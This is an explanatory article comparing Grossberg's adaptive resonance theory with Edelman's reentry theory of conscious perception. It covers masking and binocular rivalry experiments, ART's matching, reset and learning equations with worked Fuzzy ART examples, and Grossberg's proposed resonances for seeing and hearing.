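# Adaptive resonance and reentry: Grossberg's and Edelman's theories of conscious perception compared

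## Two theories of perception built on two-way signalling in the brain

Adaptive resonance theory and the theory of reentry are two accounts of how the brain produces conscious perception. Stephen Grossberg, an American mathematician and neuroscientist, introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976. Gerald Edelman, an American biologist, set out the theory of reentry in 1977 and 1978. Brain areas signal to each other in both directions, and both theories use this to explain why people see only some of what their brains process.

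*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* reports one experiment of this kind. Ten patients with electrodes implanted in their brains looked at words and sorted them by emotional tone, guessing if necessary. On some trials the experimenters masked the word by showing another pattern very close to it in time. They measured success with d′, the difference between the z-scores of the rate of correct detections and the rate of false alarms, which is zero for pure guessing. With unmasked words the patients averaged 2.24, which for an unbiased observer is about 87 per cent correct. With masked words they averaged 0.02 and all ten performed at chance, so they could not see those words.

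Masked words still reach the cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human brain, describes a representative masking study in which sites in the occipital and temporal lobes responded early whether or not a mask hid the word. From about 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, the same sites responded more strongly if it was unmasked.

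Grossberg proposes that a person sees a stimulus when signals travelling up from the senses match a learned expectation coming back down, well enough that the two sets of signals amplify and prolong each other. He calls this sustained exchange a resonance. On this account, a person would fail to see a masked word because its signals never settle into the right kind of resonance.

In Edelman's theory, a person sees a stimulus when groups of neurons in many separate areas, each processing a different aspect of the scene, signal back and forth along many parallel connections until their activity becomes coherent. He called this exchange reentry. No area directs it or contains the correct answer in advance.

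### The wiring

A neuron sends electrical pulses along a fibre, its axon, to junctions called synapses, where the pulses raise (excitation) or lower (inhibition) the activity of other neurons. Synapses vary in strength, which modellers express as a weight that multiplies the signal, so a signal of 2 crossing a synapse of weight 0.5 delivers an input of 1. In both theories, learning consists of changes in synaptic strength. Inhibition makes patterns of activity compete, and with enough inhibition in a network, one pattern can suppress the others.

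The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has many specialised areas. Signals from the eyes reach it through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays most sensory input. They arrive first in the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head, and go on to areas such as V2 and V4. From there they follow two broad routes. The "what" stream runs into the temporal lobe and supports recognition, and the "where" stream runs into the parietal lobe, where it processes spatial position and helps guide action.

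Feedforward connections run from earlier areas to later ones, feedback connections run from later areas to earlier ones, and lateral connections link neurons within an area. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* groups feedback and lateral signalling together as recurrence, and describes a practical difficulty in studying it: recurrent activity begins right after the first feedforward sweep, and from then on the two overlap in space and time. Partly for this reason, experimenters often use masking, in which a mask shown shortly after a picture helps them separate the recurrent activity from the first sweep.

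Edelman disliked the word "feedback" for reentry because engineers use it for a signal that corrects an error along a fixed path, which is better called error-correcting feedback. In the ordinary sense of the word, feedback is everywhere in the brain. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, describe links in both directions between every cortical area and the thalamus, as well as long fibres that join cortical areas to each other, either within one hemisphere or across the two. People born without the fibres that cross between hemispheres behave almost normally, and Edelman and Gally give the main role in building a conscious scene to the fibres within each hemisphere. The evidence that these run both ways is good but limited, because brain scans show where a bundle goes but not which way its axons point. Anatomists have traced individual connections in only a few cases, and most of those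 bundles were two-way.

This kind of anatomy cannot show whether Grossberg or Edelman is right, because the same fibres could carry a comparison of input with memory or a mutual exchange between areas of equal standing. The fibres also remain in place under anaesthesia, so the difference between being conscious and unconscious must lie in the activity they carry.

### What the experiments measure

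Conscious perception means experiencing the thing perceived. A patient who consciously perceives a word has the experience of seeing it, not just a visual system that responds to it. Nobody can measure this experience directly, so experimenters rely on report, which may be a spoken answer, a key press or a rating. They also measure accuracy, which doesn't always agree with report. *Investigating the role of beta and gamma tACS in visual processing* notes that people sometimes categorise a masked stimulus correctly while denying that they saw it. This makes "unseen" ambiguous, because a sceptic can always say that someone who answers correctly saw a little and was too cautious to admit it.

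The stricter test also requires accuracy to fall to chance. The experiment in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* met that standard with faces and houses. Participants could not tell which they had been shown, but the researchers could tell from the pattern of activity in the participants' visual cortex. So even by the stricter test, the brain can process images that people do not see.

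Relying on report can also miss people who are conscious but cannot communicate it. Boly, Seth and colleagues (2013), in *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, review studies in which doctors asked apparently unconscious patients to imagine playing tennis or walking around their homes, and looked for the matching brain activity. About 20 per cent of patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state could follow such commands. The test also misses some patients who respond to commands at the bedside but do not produce the expected activity in the scanner.

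These patients raise a different question from the one about masked words. Boly and colleagues distinguish the level of consciousness from its content. Level is how conscious a person is, and it drops in coma, under general anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep. Content is what the person is conscious of. A mask changes content but not level, since the patient is wide awake throughout. A person can also have plenty of content with little help from the senses. People woken from rapid-eye-movement sleep often report dreams, although the brain responds less to outside stimuli during that stage than in waking life. A theory could explain content well but explain little about level, or the reverse.

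Attention, the directing of limited resources onto a small part of what is available, should be kept separate from both. Boly and colleagues conclude that attention and consciousness can each occur without the other. Inattention can still make people miss things, as in the attentional blink, when someone busy with one target fails to notice another that follows soon after. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* compared this kind of miss with masking, using scalp recordings. Feedforward processing did not differ between the two, but between 140 and 250 milliseconds the brain joined up the parts of a figure more during the blink than under a mask. The researchers take this as a sign that local recurrent processing continued during the blink.

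If they are right, two-way signalling within the visual cortex can go on while the person misses the stimulus. That would rule out the simplest version of the idea behind both theories, that any exchange of signals is enough for conscious perception, so each theory has to specify which exchanges are.

### The binding problem

Suppose a red ball rolls past a green box. Beyond V1, different areas of the visual cortex specialise in colour, motion and form, so the ball's redness, rolling and roundness drive activity in different places. The observer nevertheless sees one red ball rolling, not a green ball or a rolling box. The question of how the brain keeps the features of each object together is called the binding problem.

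In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) proposed that when an object stimulates several maps at once, groups of neurons in those maps exchange signals, their responses become correlated in time, and this correlation ties the object's features together. The obvious alternative is a master area that collects the results, but Edelman observed that there appears to be no such area. He also rejected any solution that relies on a homunculus, a little observer inside the head who inspects the maps and puts the picture together. The observer's own perception would then need explaining.

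Grossberg (1999), in *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, also ruled out homunculi but was more concerned with how a part depends on the whole. If someone clips the vowel off a recording of the word "go", what remains may sound like a chirp rather than a "g". The brain therefore cannot be identifying each piece separately and then adding them up. Grossberg (2019), in *The resonant brain*, makes a similar point about vision. Brightening an object in a picture can make it look closer, and changes in perceived colour or form can alter perceived motion. These effects would be odd if each specialised area finished its own processing before passing on the result.

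If this is correct, the usual statement of the problem is a little misleading, because it suggests that the features are complete before they are combined. The areas seem to influence each other's results while those results are still forming, and two-way connections are an obvious way to do that. An object is also more than a set of features that occur together. *The Importance of Being Relevant* argues that an object must persist, stand out from other objects and matter to whatever the brain is doing, and that signals returning to earlier areas select the features that meet those requirements.

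### Binocular rivalry as a method

Masked and visible words differ both in what the patient sees and in what is on the screen. The researchers who recorded from the ten patients partly addressed this confound by including trials with a mask and no word. They subtracted the voltages on those trials from the voltages on masked-word trials, which removes the response to the mask if the responses to the mask and the word simply add. The displays in the masked and unmasked conditions still differ, however.

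Binocular rivalry avoids this. If the left eye is shown vertical stripes and the right eye horizontal ones, people mostly see the two sets alternate every few seconds rather than combine into a grid, even though the stimulus does not change. The observer presses a key at each switch, and the experimenter looks for brain activity that switches at the same time. Such activity is a candidate for the neural basis of the percept, while activity that stays the same presumably reflects the stimulus.

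It is only a candidate, because the observer's decisions and key presses alternate on the same schedule, and attention may well move from one image to the other as well. Rivalry controls for the stimulus but does not, on its own, control for report or attention.

A related technique uses a strong pattern shown to one eye to keep an image shown to the other eye out of awareness. Yang, Huang and Yeh (2019) used it in *Can Semantic Information be Temporally Integrated Under Interocular Suppression?* to hide sequences of four Chinese characters. They found that areas on the underside of the temporal lobe responded to the characters whether or not people were aware of them.

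Both theories offer an explanation for rivalry. Edelman and Gally attribute the switching to changes that activity produces in neurons or synapses, so the effect of a constant input can change. Grossberg (2020), in *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing*, lists rivalry among the phenomena his models of the visual cortex already explain.

### Where Grossberg and Edelman started

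Grossberg developed ART to solve a problem in learning. He had been writing differential equations for networks of neurons since 1957, when he was a first-year student, and he published two papers in 1976 that led to the theory. Grossberg (2013) recounts in *Adaptive resonance theory* that one paper described networks in which cells compete to represent each input, and showed that what such networks learn can be unstable. The other introduced ART as the remedy. Learned expectations, sent back down to meet the incoming pattern, could protect old memories from new inputs.

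In 1980 Grossberg published *How does a brain build a cognitive code?*, which derives the theory from a thought experiment about how a brain could correct a coding error that no single cell can detect. He also named the general problem the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system that learns quickly is usually in danger of forgetting what it learned earlier, but a person can learn a new friend's face in minutes without forgetting their parents' faces.

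In 1999 Grossberg called the claim that all conscious states are resonant states a central hypothesis of ART "since its inception", but in 2020 wrote that ART was not derived to explain consciousness and that the connection became clear as the theory matured. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, the equations came from work on the problem of learning.

Edelman came from immunology, and shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on the structure of antibodies. *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014), an obituary by a former colleague, traces his later ideas back to that work. The immune system keeps a huge and varied stock of antibodies and multiplies whichever ones happen to fit a new invader, rather than designing one for each. Edelman thought brains might work in a similar way.

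Edelman explained in 1993 that two observations led him in that direction. Individual brains differ in their fine structure far more than any engineered machine could tolerate, yet they work. And the world does not come to a newborn animal already divided into labelled objects. Both facts would be serious problems if the brain were a computer following instructions, but if experience selects among groups of neurons, it needs those groups to vary. Brains built this way have no common code for passing results from one map to another, and Edelman proposed reentry to solve this problem.

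Edelman set out his theory in a 1977 typescript, *Group Degenerate Selection and Phasic Reentrant Signaling*, and published it in *The Mindful Brain* (Edelman and Mountcastle, 1978), a book that grew out of a meeting in June 1977. From the start, he proposed that the conscious state results from reentrant signalling that involves "associations between stored patterns and current sensory or internal input". This is close to Grossberg's idea that expectations meet the incoming signal. Matching in ART is a test that the input can fail, which an association alone is not, but the two theories began closer together than the problems behind them would suggest.

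## How an adaptive resonance circuit matches, searches and learns

Adults reach accurately for things they see, and this skill seems stable. But if they put on prisms that invert the view, their reaching becomes inaccurate and then adapts quickly. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive and Motivational Theory*, used this example to explain the stability–plasticity dilemma. The synapses involved can evidently change fast, so something must stop them from changing with every signal that crosses them.

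Reaching later became a poor example, because by 2013 Grossberg thought the brain should forget old settings for movement. Commands that suit a child's arm would misdirect an adult's. He limited ART to perception and recognition, where old knowledge usually stays useful.

Recognition can go wrong in a small network whose learned weights are not protected. Suppose the cells in one level respond to features and those in another stand for categories. Each category cell adds up the signals it receives through its weights. The cell with the largest total suppresses the others, and its weights shift towards the current input. Modellers call this competitive learning.

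A string of six digits can represent a pattern of six features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Suppose one category starts with the weights 111000. If learning is fast, an input of 011100 changes the weights to 011100. The next inputs are 001110 and then 000111. Each input shares two of its three features with the one before, so the same category keeps winning as long as no other fits better. Its final weights, 000111, share no features with its initial ones. Grossberg found this instability in 1976, and it can arise when there are many more input patterns than category cells.

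### The thought experiment

In Grossberg's 1980 thought experiment, no single cell can detect the coding error. Grossberg (2021) repeats in *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* that he originally worried about such errors because a brain can acquire them while its interactions with the world are simple, and they become apparent only when the world becomes more demanding.

Suppose the network has learned a category for dogs, and a fox then activates it. Activity at the category level is the same as it would be for a dog, so the error is detectable only by combining that activity with the fox features active at the level below. The network has to compare the fox's features with a dog's, and since no dog is in view, only the active category can supply the dog's features. Grossberg concludes that while the network was learning to classify dogs, the category cells must also have learned to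 send the dog pattern back down as a top-down expectation.

The comparison shows that an error occurred but not which category cells caused it, since any of them might have sent the mismatched pattern. The correcting signal therefore has to go to all category cells equally. Grossberg calls this signal nonspecific arousal.

Grossberg had already met a version of this problem in experiments on conditioning. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts a shock, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light. The animal does not learn to fear the tone if the shock stays the same, but it does if the shock becomes stronger. A surprised animal cannot tell which of the many cues it had been ignoring was the important one, so Grossberg reasoned that surprise must act on all of them.

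Grossberg had a separate orienting system reset the category after a mismatch. He argued that if the mismatch switched off the category directly, the network would get stuck. Switching off the dog category would remove its expectation, so the fox's features would return in full and activate the dog category again. He therefore made the suppression outlast the mismatch, which gives the fox's features time to activate another category.

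The orienting system must also distinguish a mismatch from an absence of input, because both leave the feature cells quiet. In Grossberg's circuit, each input branches to excite both the feature cells and the orienting system, while active feature cells inhibit the orienting system. When no input arrives, nothing excites the orienting system. When an input fits the expectation, the feature cells stay active and keep the orienting system from firing. A mismatch silences many of the feature cells, so the inhibition drops while the excitation continues, and the orienting system fires.

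Grossberg assigns this role to a group of structures that includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory. He noted in 1984 that rats without a hippocampus fail to turn towards something new while running to a reward. This finding fits the proposal but falls far short of showing that the hippocampus measures how well an input matches an expectation.

A burst of arousal needs to shut off only the active category cells, even though it reaches all of them equally. Grossberg's solution depends on neurons using up their chemical transmitter as they signal. He paired each category cell (the on-cell) with an off-cell that can suppress it, and gave both a constant background signal.

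For example, suppose the fraction of transmitter available settles at 1/(1 + S), where S is the signal that uses it up, and a cell's output is its signal multiplied by its transmitter. With a background signal of 1, each cell in an idle pair has half its transmitter left. An active on-cell receives an extra 2, which raises its signal to 3 and leaves it with a quarter of its transmitter. Its output is still higher than its off-cell's, at 0.75 to 0.5. A burst then adds 3 to both cells' signals before the transmitter has time to recover. The on-cell's output rises to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, but the off-cell's rises to 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the off-cell suppresses the on-cell. In an idle pair, the same burst raises both outputs to 2, so neither cell suppresses the other.

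Grossberg proved that the result also holds for other numbers. When signals are proportional to inputs, a burst above a fixed size reverses every active pair, however strong the pair's input, and leaves idle pairs alone.

After the reset, another category has to take over. Grossberg's category cells compete for a roughly fixed total of activity, so when the winner drops out, cells with weaker inputs become more active. Without this increase, they might be too weak to have any effect on the second attempt.

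The thought experiment makes a good case that a network which classifies by competition, and has no separate store of old inputs, needs learned feedback and a lasting reset. It doesn't establish that ART is the "unique solution" to the problem of correcting errors in a changing world, as Grossberg (2021) calls it in *Attention*. When he argued in 1984 that only the category could supply the expected pattern, he added "in the present framework", meaning a network with these two levels. A different system could store examples of old inputs elsewhere and rehearse them along with new ones, which is a common way to protect artificial networks from forgetting.

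### The equations for activity and learning

Grossberg describes the activity x of a cell with the shunting equation, which has the same form as the equation physiologists use for the voltage across a neuron's membrane:

dx/dt = −Ax + (B − x)E − (x + C)I

The left side is the rate at which activity changes. On the right, −Ax makes activity decay to zero, its resting level, when there is no input. E is the total excitatory input, which pushes activity up towards a ceiling of B. Because E is multiplied by (B − x), it has less effect as activity approaches the ceiling. I is the total inhibitory input, which pushes activity down towards a floor of −C and has less effect near the floor.

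For constant inputs, activity settles where dx/dt is zero, which gives x = (BE − CI)/(A + E + I). In a two-cell example with A = B = 1 and C = 0, each cell's own input excites it and its neighbour's input inhibits it, an arrangement called on-centre off-surround. Inputs of 2 and 1 produce activities of 0.5 and 0.25. If both inputs become a hundred times stronger, the activities are about 0.66 and 0.33, so one cell is still twice as active as the other. Without the inhibition they would be 0.995 and 0.990, almost equal. Grossberg calls the underlying problem the noise–saturation dilemma, in which noise hides weak inputs and strong inputs drive all the cells to their maximum.

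The same circuit can compare two patterns. If C is also 1, each cell's activity is (E − I)/(1 + E + I). Inputs of 3 to one cell and 1 to another give the first cell an activity of 0.4. If an expectation adds the same pattern, the inputs become 6 and 2, and the match raises the first cell's activity to 0.44. If the expectation adds the reverse pattern, both inputs become 4, and the mismatch reduces both activities to zero. Grossberg emphasised this in 1984 because it meant that mismatch detection did not have to evolve from scratch, since cells that can register patterns over a wide range of intensities already have most of what it requires.

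Learning follows a different equation:

dw/dt = f(g − w)

Here w is the weight of a connection, f is a signal that acts as a gate, and g depends on the activity that the weight is learning. When f is zero, the weight does not change, so a memory can last for years without use. When f is positive, the weight moves up or down towards g. For example, if f is 0.5, g is 1 and w is 0.2, the weight rises at a rate of 0.4, and the rise slows as the weight gets closer to 1.

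In ART, the weights of a category's upward and downward connections can change only while the category is active. The upward connections learn which features should activate the category, and the downward ones learn which features the category should expect. The learning equation does not prevent drift by itself. If the fox's features remained fully active while the dog category was active, the dog category would learn the fox. ART prevents this by allowing learning only when the category and its features resonate for long enough, and by using a matching rule to restrict which features can stay active.

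### Why an expectation alone does not fire feature cells

The circuit that compared two patterns has a flaw. An expectation of 3 and 1, with no sensory input, would produce the same activity of 0.4 as a real input of 3 and 1. A brain built like that would tend to perceive whatever it expected.

The ART matching rule deals with this by balancing excitation against inhibition. An active category excites the cells for its expected features and also inhibits all feature cells. Suppose it adds 1 to each expected feature's cell and subtracts 1 from every cell. The cell for an expected feature gets a net signal of zero, so it fires only when an input of 1 arrives from the senses. The cell for an unexpected feature gets −1, which cancels its input. Only features that are both present and expected stay active. In the full model, the top-down signal also amplifies the response of the cells that match.

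Grossberg's example of priming is a person who is told to find a yellow ball as fast as possible to win a large prize. The expectation makes the relevant cells respond sooner and more strongly when the ball appears, but it doesn't normally make the person see a ball that isn't there. Mental imagery is an exception, in which Grossberg proposes that signals from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to control action, can turn down the inhibition so that an expectation fires feature cells on its own. He suggests that hallucinations in schizophrenia may occur when this control becomes persistently overactive.

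Some physiological evidence supports the matching rule. Grossberg cites recordings that Sillito and colleagues made in 1994 from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Feedback from V1 was only strong enough to affect relay cells that the retina was also exciting. He also cites many experiments in which attention increased the response to a matching stimulus. This is harder to reconcile with models in which feedback cancels the input it predicts, though a brain could use both methods in different cells.

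None of this is specific to ART, however. Grossberg notes that physiologists often call the same arrangement "biased competition", and that Reynolds and Heeger's 2009 model of attention uses the same equation as one of the ART models. A scientist could accept the matching rule and still doubt that the brain has an orienting system that searches for categories.

### One input, two outcomes

Grossberg turned these principles into algorithms with Gail Carpenter, a mathematician at Boston University who was his main collaborator on ART. Their first algorithm, ART 1, accepts only features that are present or absent. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended it to features with graded values. Where ART 1 takes the features that two patterns have in common, Fuzzy ART takes the smaller of the two values for each feature, an operation written ∧. For instance, (0.8, 0.3) ∧ (0.5, 0.6)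 is (0.5, 0.3).

Fuzzy ART replaces the differential equations with three formulas. From here on, I is the input pattern instead of inhibition, w is a category's weights, which also serve as its prototype, and |·| is the sum of a pattern's values.

Choice: T = |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|)

Match: |I ∧ w| / |I| ≥ ρ

Update: new w = β(I ∧ w) + (1 − β) × old w

The choice formula represents the upward signals and the competition, and the category with the largest T becomes active. Because the constant α is small, T is close to the fraction of the prototype that the input contains. The match formula then gives the fraction of the input that the prototype accounts for, which must reach the vigilance ρ. In the circuit, the input excites the orienting system with strength ρ|I| and the surviving features inhibit it with strength |I ∧ w|, so a reset occurs when the excitation is larger. The update formula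 describes learning. With fast learning, β is 1 and the new prototype is I ∧ w.

Suppose the network has two categories, Left with the prototype 111000 and Right with 000111, and receives the input 110100.

| Category | Prototype | Overlap with input | Choice, with α near zero | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 111000 | 110000 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 000111 | 000100 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

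The last two columns agree only because the input and both prototypes all contain three features. Choice divides by the size of the prototype, while match divides by the size of the input.

Left wins the competition and sends down its expectation, which suppresses the fourth feature. The match of 2/3 exceeds the vigilance of 0.6, so the category and the two remaining features excite each other and resonate. Left's prototype then shrinks from 111000 to 110000, dropping the feature that its members do not share.

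With vigilance at 0.8, Left's match is too poor, so the orienting system resets it. Right also fails, with a match of 1/3, so the network tries an unused category. Unused categories start with every weight at 1, so they match any input perfectly. Learning then reduces the new category's weights to 110100, and the network has three categories. If unused categories compete from the start, the new one has a choice value of 3/6, so the network selects it before trying Right, but the outcome is the same.

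Higher vigilance therefore produces narrower categories, down to a category for a single pattern. A network can also raise vigilance when it makes a mistake. Suppose vigilance is 0.6, the network puts 110100 in Left, and a teacher says this is wrong. Vigilance rises to just above 2/3, enough to reset Left and restart the search. Carpenter and Grossberg call this match tracking. It keeps categories as broad as they can be without causing errors, so the network can have a general category for faces and a specific one for a particular friend's face.

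### Why learning is stable, and what that costs

The prototype in this example lost a feature and could not have gained one. During resonance, a feature stays active only if it is present in both the input and the prototype. The weights move towards this shared pattern, which is never larger than the prototype, so no weight can increase. The weights also cannot fall below zero, so they must eventually settle. With fast learning and features that are either present or absent, Left can change at most twice, from three features to two and from two to one.

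This is enough to stop the drift that occurred under competitive learning. Suppose a category has the prototype 111000, vigilance is 0.6 and the circuit receives the same sequence of inputs. The first, 011100, shrinks the prototype to 011000. The next, 001110, then has a match of only 1/3, so it goes to another category.

The guarantee covers the weights, not the quality of the categories. For one thing, the categories depend on the order of the inputs. With the earlier Left and Right categories and vigilance at 0.6, presenting 110100 first shrinks Left to 110000. The next input, 101000, then has a match of only 1/2 with Left, so it gets a new category. In the reverse order, 101000 joins Left and 110100 gets its own category. Because of this order dependence, ART 1 and fuzzy ART lack statistical consistency, the property that an estimate approaches the true answer as the amount of data grows.

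Noise causes a related problem. Suppose 111000 loses a feature to noise and reaches the network as 110000. Left contains every feature of the noisy input, so the match is perfect and passes at any vigilance, and Left permanently loses its third feature. The clean pattern 111000 then has a match of only 2/3 with Left, so at a vigilance of 0.8 the network rejects Left and creates a new category for a pattern it had already learned. Noisy data can produce a great many of these extra categories.

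Slower learning is one remedy. If β is 0.1, a single noisy input reduces the weight of the missing feature only from 1 to 0.9. But the weight never recovers, and after 20 such inputs it is about 0.12. Slow learning also reduces the effect of input order on the results, though it doesn't eliminate it. However, the circuit can then no longer learn from a single example, which was much of the reason for building ART.

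Another remedy, complement coding, adds a second half to each input that marks the absent features, so 111000 becomes 111000 000111. All inputs then have the same total, here 6. The noisy pattern becomes 110000 001111, and its match with Left falls from 1 to 5/6. At a vigilance of 0.8, Left accepts it and loses one weight. The clean pattern then also has a match of 5/6, so the category does not split. At a vigilance of 0.9, however, the noisy pattern would still get its own category. Complement coding also limits how far a prototype can shrink, because at least a fraction ρ of the total must remain after every match.

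Carpenter blames the proliferation of categories on combining fast learning and noisy data with the rule that only one category can be active at a time. In her distributed ART, several categories can be active together, and each learns according to how active it is. When only one is active, the model reduces to fuzzy ART. Other researchers have replaced the prototypes with bell-shaped probability distributions, which are less sensitive to noise. But these categories are less stable, and they can still proliferate if learning continues indefinitely.

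Reading fuzzy ART too literally as a theory of the brain would be a mistake. Grossberg accepts that people can revise an old memory when it leads to a wrong prediction, but a weight that can only shrink does not seem able to do this. The stability theorems apply to the algorithms, but how far they apply to the cortex depends on how closely its synapses follow the same rules, which is much less certain.

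### Acetylcholine as a control for vigilance

In the algorithms, vigilance is a number. Grossberg proposes that acetylcholine, a chemical that alters how readily neurons respond to their other inputs, plays the same role in the brain.

Grossberg (2017), in *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory*, proposes that unexpected events activate the nucleus basalis of Meynert, a cluster of neurons near the base of the brain that supplies the cortex with acetylcholine. In cells in layer 5, one of the cortex's six layers, acetylcholine weakens a current that normally makes a neuron harder to fire just after it has fired. These cells then respond more easily, and in the model a smaller mismatch is enough to cause a reset. In an earlier version of ART with more realistic neurons, a mismatch between the cortex and the thalamus activates the nonspecific thalamus, which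 then activates the nucleus basalis.

As evidence, Grossberg cites anatomical studies of the pathway from the nonspecific thalamus to the nucleus basalis, which the proposal requires. The other evidence comes mostly from disorders. In 2006 Grossberg and Seidman predicted that vigilance is stuck at a high level in some autistic people, who would therefore form unusually narrow categories. Perry and colleagues had already reported in 2001 that autistic people had abnormal acetylcholine signalling in the frontal and parietal cortex, along with abnormalities in the nucleus basalis. Grossberg also suggests that vigilance stays too low in amnesia caused by damage to the inner part of the temporal lobe, and that Alzheimer's disease impairs the control of vigilance.

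These findings fit the proposal but do not test it very severely. A parameter that can be too high or too low can be made to fit most disorders in which people categorise unusually, unless someone measures acetylcholine independently. Even if a group of patients has both narrow categories and abnormal acetylcholine, one may not cause the other. Acetylcholine also has broad effects on attention and learning, which could change how people categorise in a way other than the one proposed.

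Grossberg has also changed his mind about which chemical does what. In 1984 he thought that acetylcholine probably carried the learned expectations, and that the arousal after a mismatch depended on a different group of transmitters, which includes noradrenaline and dopamine. The thought experiment specifies functions and not chemistry, so this change is no objection to the circuit, but it means that a role for acetylcholine in vigilance is an addition to ART and not a consequence of it. A better test would be to raise or lower acetylcholine while people or animals learn categories, and check whether the categories become narrower or broader as predicted, beyond any effect of a change in general alertness.

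## Grossberg's claim that conscious states are resonant states

A network could match, search and learn as ART requires without having any experiences. Grossberg nevertheless holds that all conscious states are resonant states, and in 2021 he traced this prediction to the 1980 paper with the thought experiment. *A Plastic Temporal Brain Code for Conscious State Generation* instead treats the claim as a later extension of ART, along with Grossberg's accounts of attention and volition.

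In 1999 Grossberg named the claim the "ART Hypothesis" and added that the converse, that all resonant states are conscious, was "not yet asserted". By 2019 he had rejected the converse. On this view, resonance is therefore necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Finding a conscious state without a resonance would refute the claim, whereas finding a resonance without consciousness would only require Grossberg to explain what that resonance lacks.

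### The argument from hearing

Much of Grossberg's case in 1999 came from hearing, where conscious perception can lag behind a sound by 100 milliseconds or more. Richard Warren and colleagues found that when a burst of noise comes just before "eel is on the orange", listeners hear "peel". If the last word is "wagon", they hear "wheel". So a later word can change what people hear at the start of the sentence.

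In Grossberg's explanation, working memory holds the noise and the words after it. These activate learned word categories, whose expectations select the matching parts of the noise. The listener hears the first word only when this exchange has settled into a resonance, and by then the last word has arrived, so the brain does not have to work backwards in time. If silence replaces the noise, listeners hear "eel", because under the matching rule an expectation cannot produce a sound from silence.

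Bruno Repp's experiments with pairs of syllables are a harder test, because a model has to get the timing right. When the silence between the syllables is short, listeners hear "ib" and "ga" as "iga", and "ib" and "ba" as "iba". They need 100 to 150 milliseconds more silence to hear the two syllables separately in "ib–ba" than in "ib–ga". Grossberg, Boardman and Cohen simulated this result. In their model, the g mismatches the b and resets it before it can resonate, so the listener never hears the b. In "ib–ba", the second b matches the first and prolongs its resonance, so the listener hears one continuous sound across the silence. If the silence is long enough, the first resonance runs down and the second b starts a new one.

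These results are good evidence that conscious hearing depends on a slow process that later sounds can influence, but they do not show that the process must be a resonance. A system that collected sounds for a fraction of a second and then chose the most likely interpretation would also let later words affect how earlier ones are heard, though it would still have to reproduce Repp's timing.

### Six kinds of resonance

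By 2017 Grossberg had classified the resonances that he thinks support consciousness. *Explaining Conscious Experience with Brain Resonance*, a lecture abstract from the International Neural Network Society, lists six.

| Resonance | What exchanges signals | Experience it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface–shroud | V4 and the posterior parietal cortex | Seeing |
| Feature–category | V4 and the inferotemporal cortex | Recognising objects and scenes |
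| Stream–shroud | Separate streams of sound and the attention focused on them | Hearing |
| Spectral–pitch-and-timbre | Cells for sound frequencies and cells for pitch and timbre | Recognising the source of a sound |
| Item–list | Working memory for speech sounds and learned categories for words | Recognising speech and language |
| Cognitive–emotional | Sensory and orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala and hypothalamus | Feeling emotions |

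Seeing here means experiencing qualities such as colour and brightness, which philosophers call qualia, and recognising means knowing what an object is. The inferotemporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, belongs to the "what" stream, while the posterior parietal cortex belongs to the "where" stream. Both resonances involve V4, so they can synchronise, which lets a person see a familiar object and know what it is in a single experience.

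The resonance for recognising sounds helps explain how people follow one voice at a noisy party. Cells for different pitches compete, and the winner sends down an expectation that keeps the frequencies belonging to its pitch and suppresses the others. The suppressed frequencies can then resonate with another pitch in a separate stream, which the listener hears as another voice.

*Neural Dynamics of Autistic Repetitive Behaviors and Fragile X Syndrome* describes a loop involved in feelings, which connects brain areas that identify an object with areas that register its value. Sensory cortex sends signals to the amygdala, a deep brain structure important for emotion. The amygdala sends signals to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, where they increase attention to objects the person values. If the loop stays active long enough, it can support a conscious feeling and release actions suited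 to that feeling.

### How someone sees a book in front of a ruler

Grossberg's account of seeing is the most detailed of the six. Suppose a red book stands on a desk and hides the middle of a long green ruler. Part of the book's left edge falls on one eye's blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no receptors. Blood vessels in front of the retina hide other parts of the scene.

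The visual cortex first detects edges. Simple cells in V1 respond to a change from dark to light or from light to dark, but not to both. A book may be darker than the desk and lighter than a shadow, so no one type of simple cell could detect its whole outline. Complex cells can, because they add the signals for both kinds of change. As a result, a complex cell cannot register which side of an edge is lighter, or what colour either side is. Grossberg concludes that "all boundaries are invisible", and that people see only the surfaces inside them.

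The outline still has a gap at the blind spot. Grossberg proposes that bipole cells in V2 close it. A bipole cell fires without direct input only if it receives signals from roughly aligned edges on both sides. *How the venetian blind percept emerges from the laminar cortical dynamics* gives equations for this. The two sides excite the bipole cell by amounts H₁ and H₂. Each side also drives an inhibitory cell, and the two inhibitory cells suppress each other. Their activities, s₁ and s₂, settle where s₁ = H₁ − s₁s₂ and s₂ = H₂ − s₁s₂.

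If only one side provides excitation of 1, the inhibition is also 1, so they cancel. If both sides provide 1, the excitation totals 2, but each inhibitory cell settles at about 0.62, so the total inhibition is only about 1.24 and the bipole cell fires. This lets the parts of the book's edge above and below the blind spot join up, while preventing a single edge from extending into empty space. Grossberg cites recordings by von der Heydt and colleagues from V2 cells that behave this way.

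The brain processes colour separately. To avoid mistaking a change in lighting for a change in the object, it suppresses colour signals across uniform areas and keeps those near edges. The book's red therefore survives only in a strip just inside its outline. It then spreads from cell to cell until it reaches a boundary. In the equations for V4, the rate of spread between two neighbouring cells is 1000/(1 + 400b), where b is the strength of the boundary between them. The rate is 1000 without a boundary and about 2.5 with a boundary of strength 1. If the outline had a large gap, the red would leak out and the contrast between the book and the desk would disappear.

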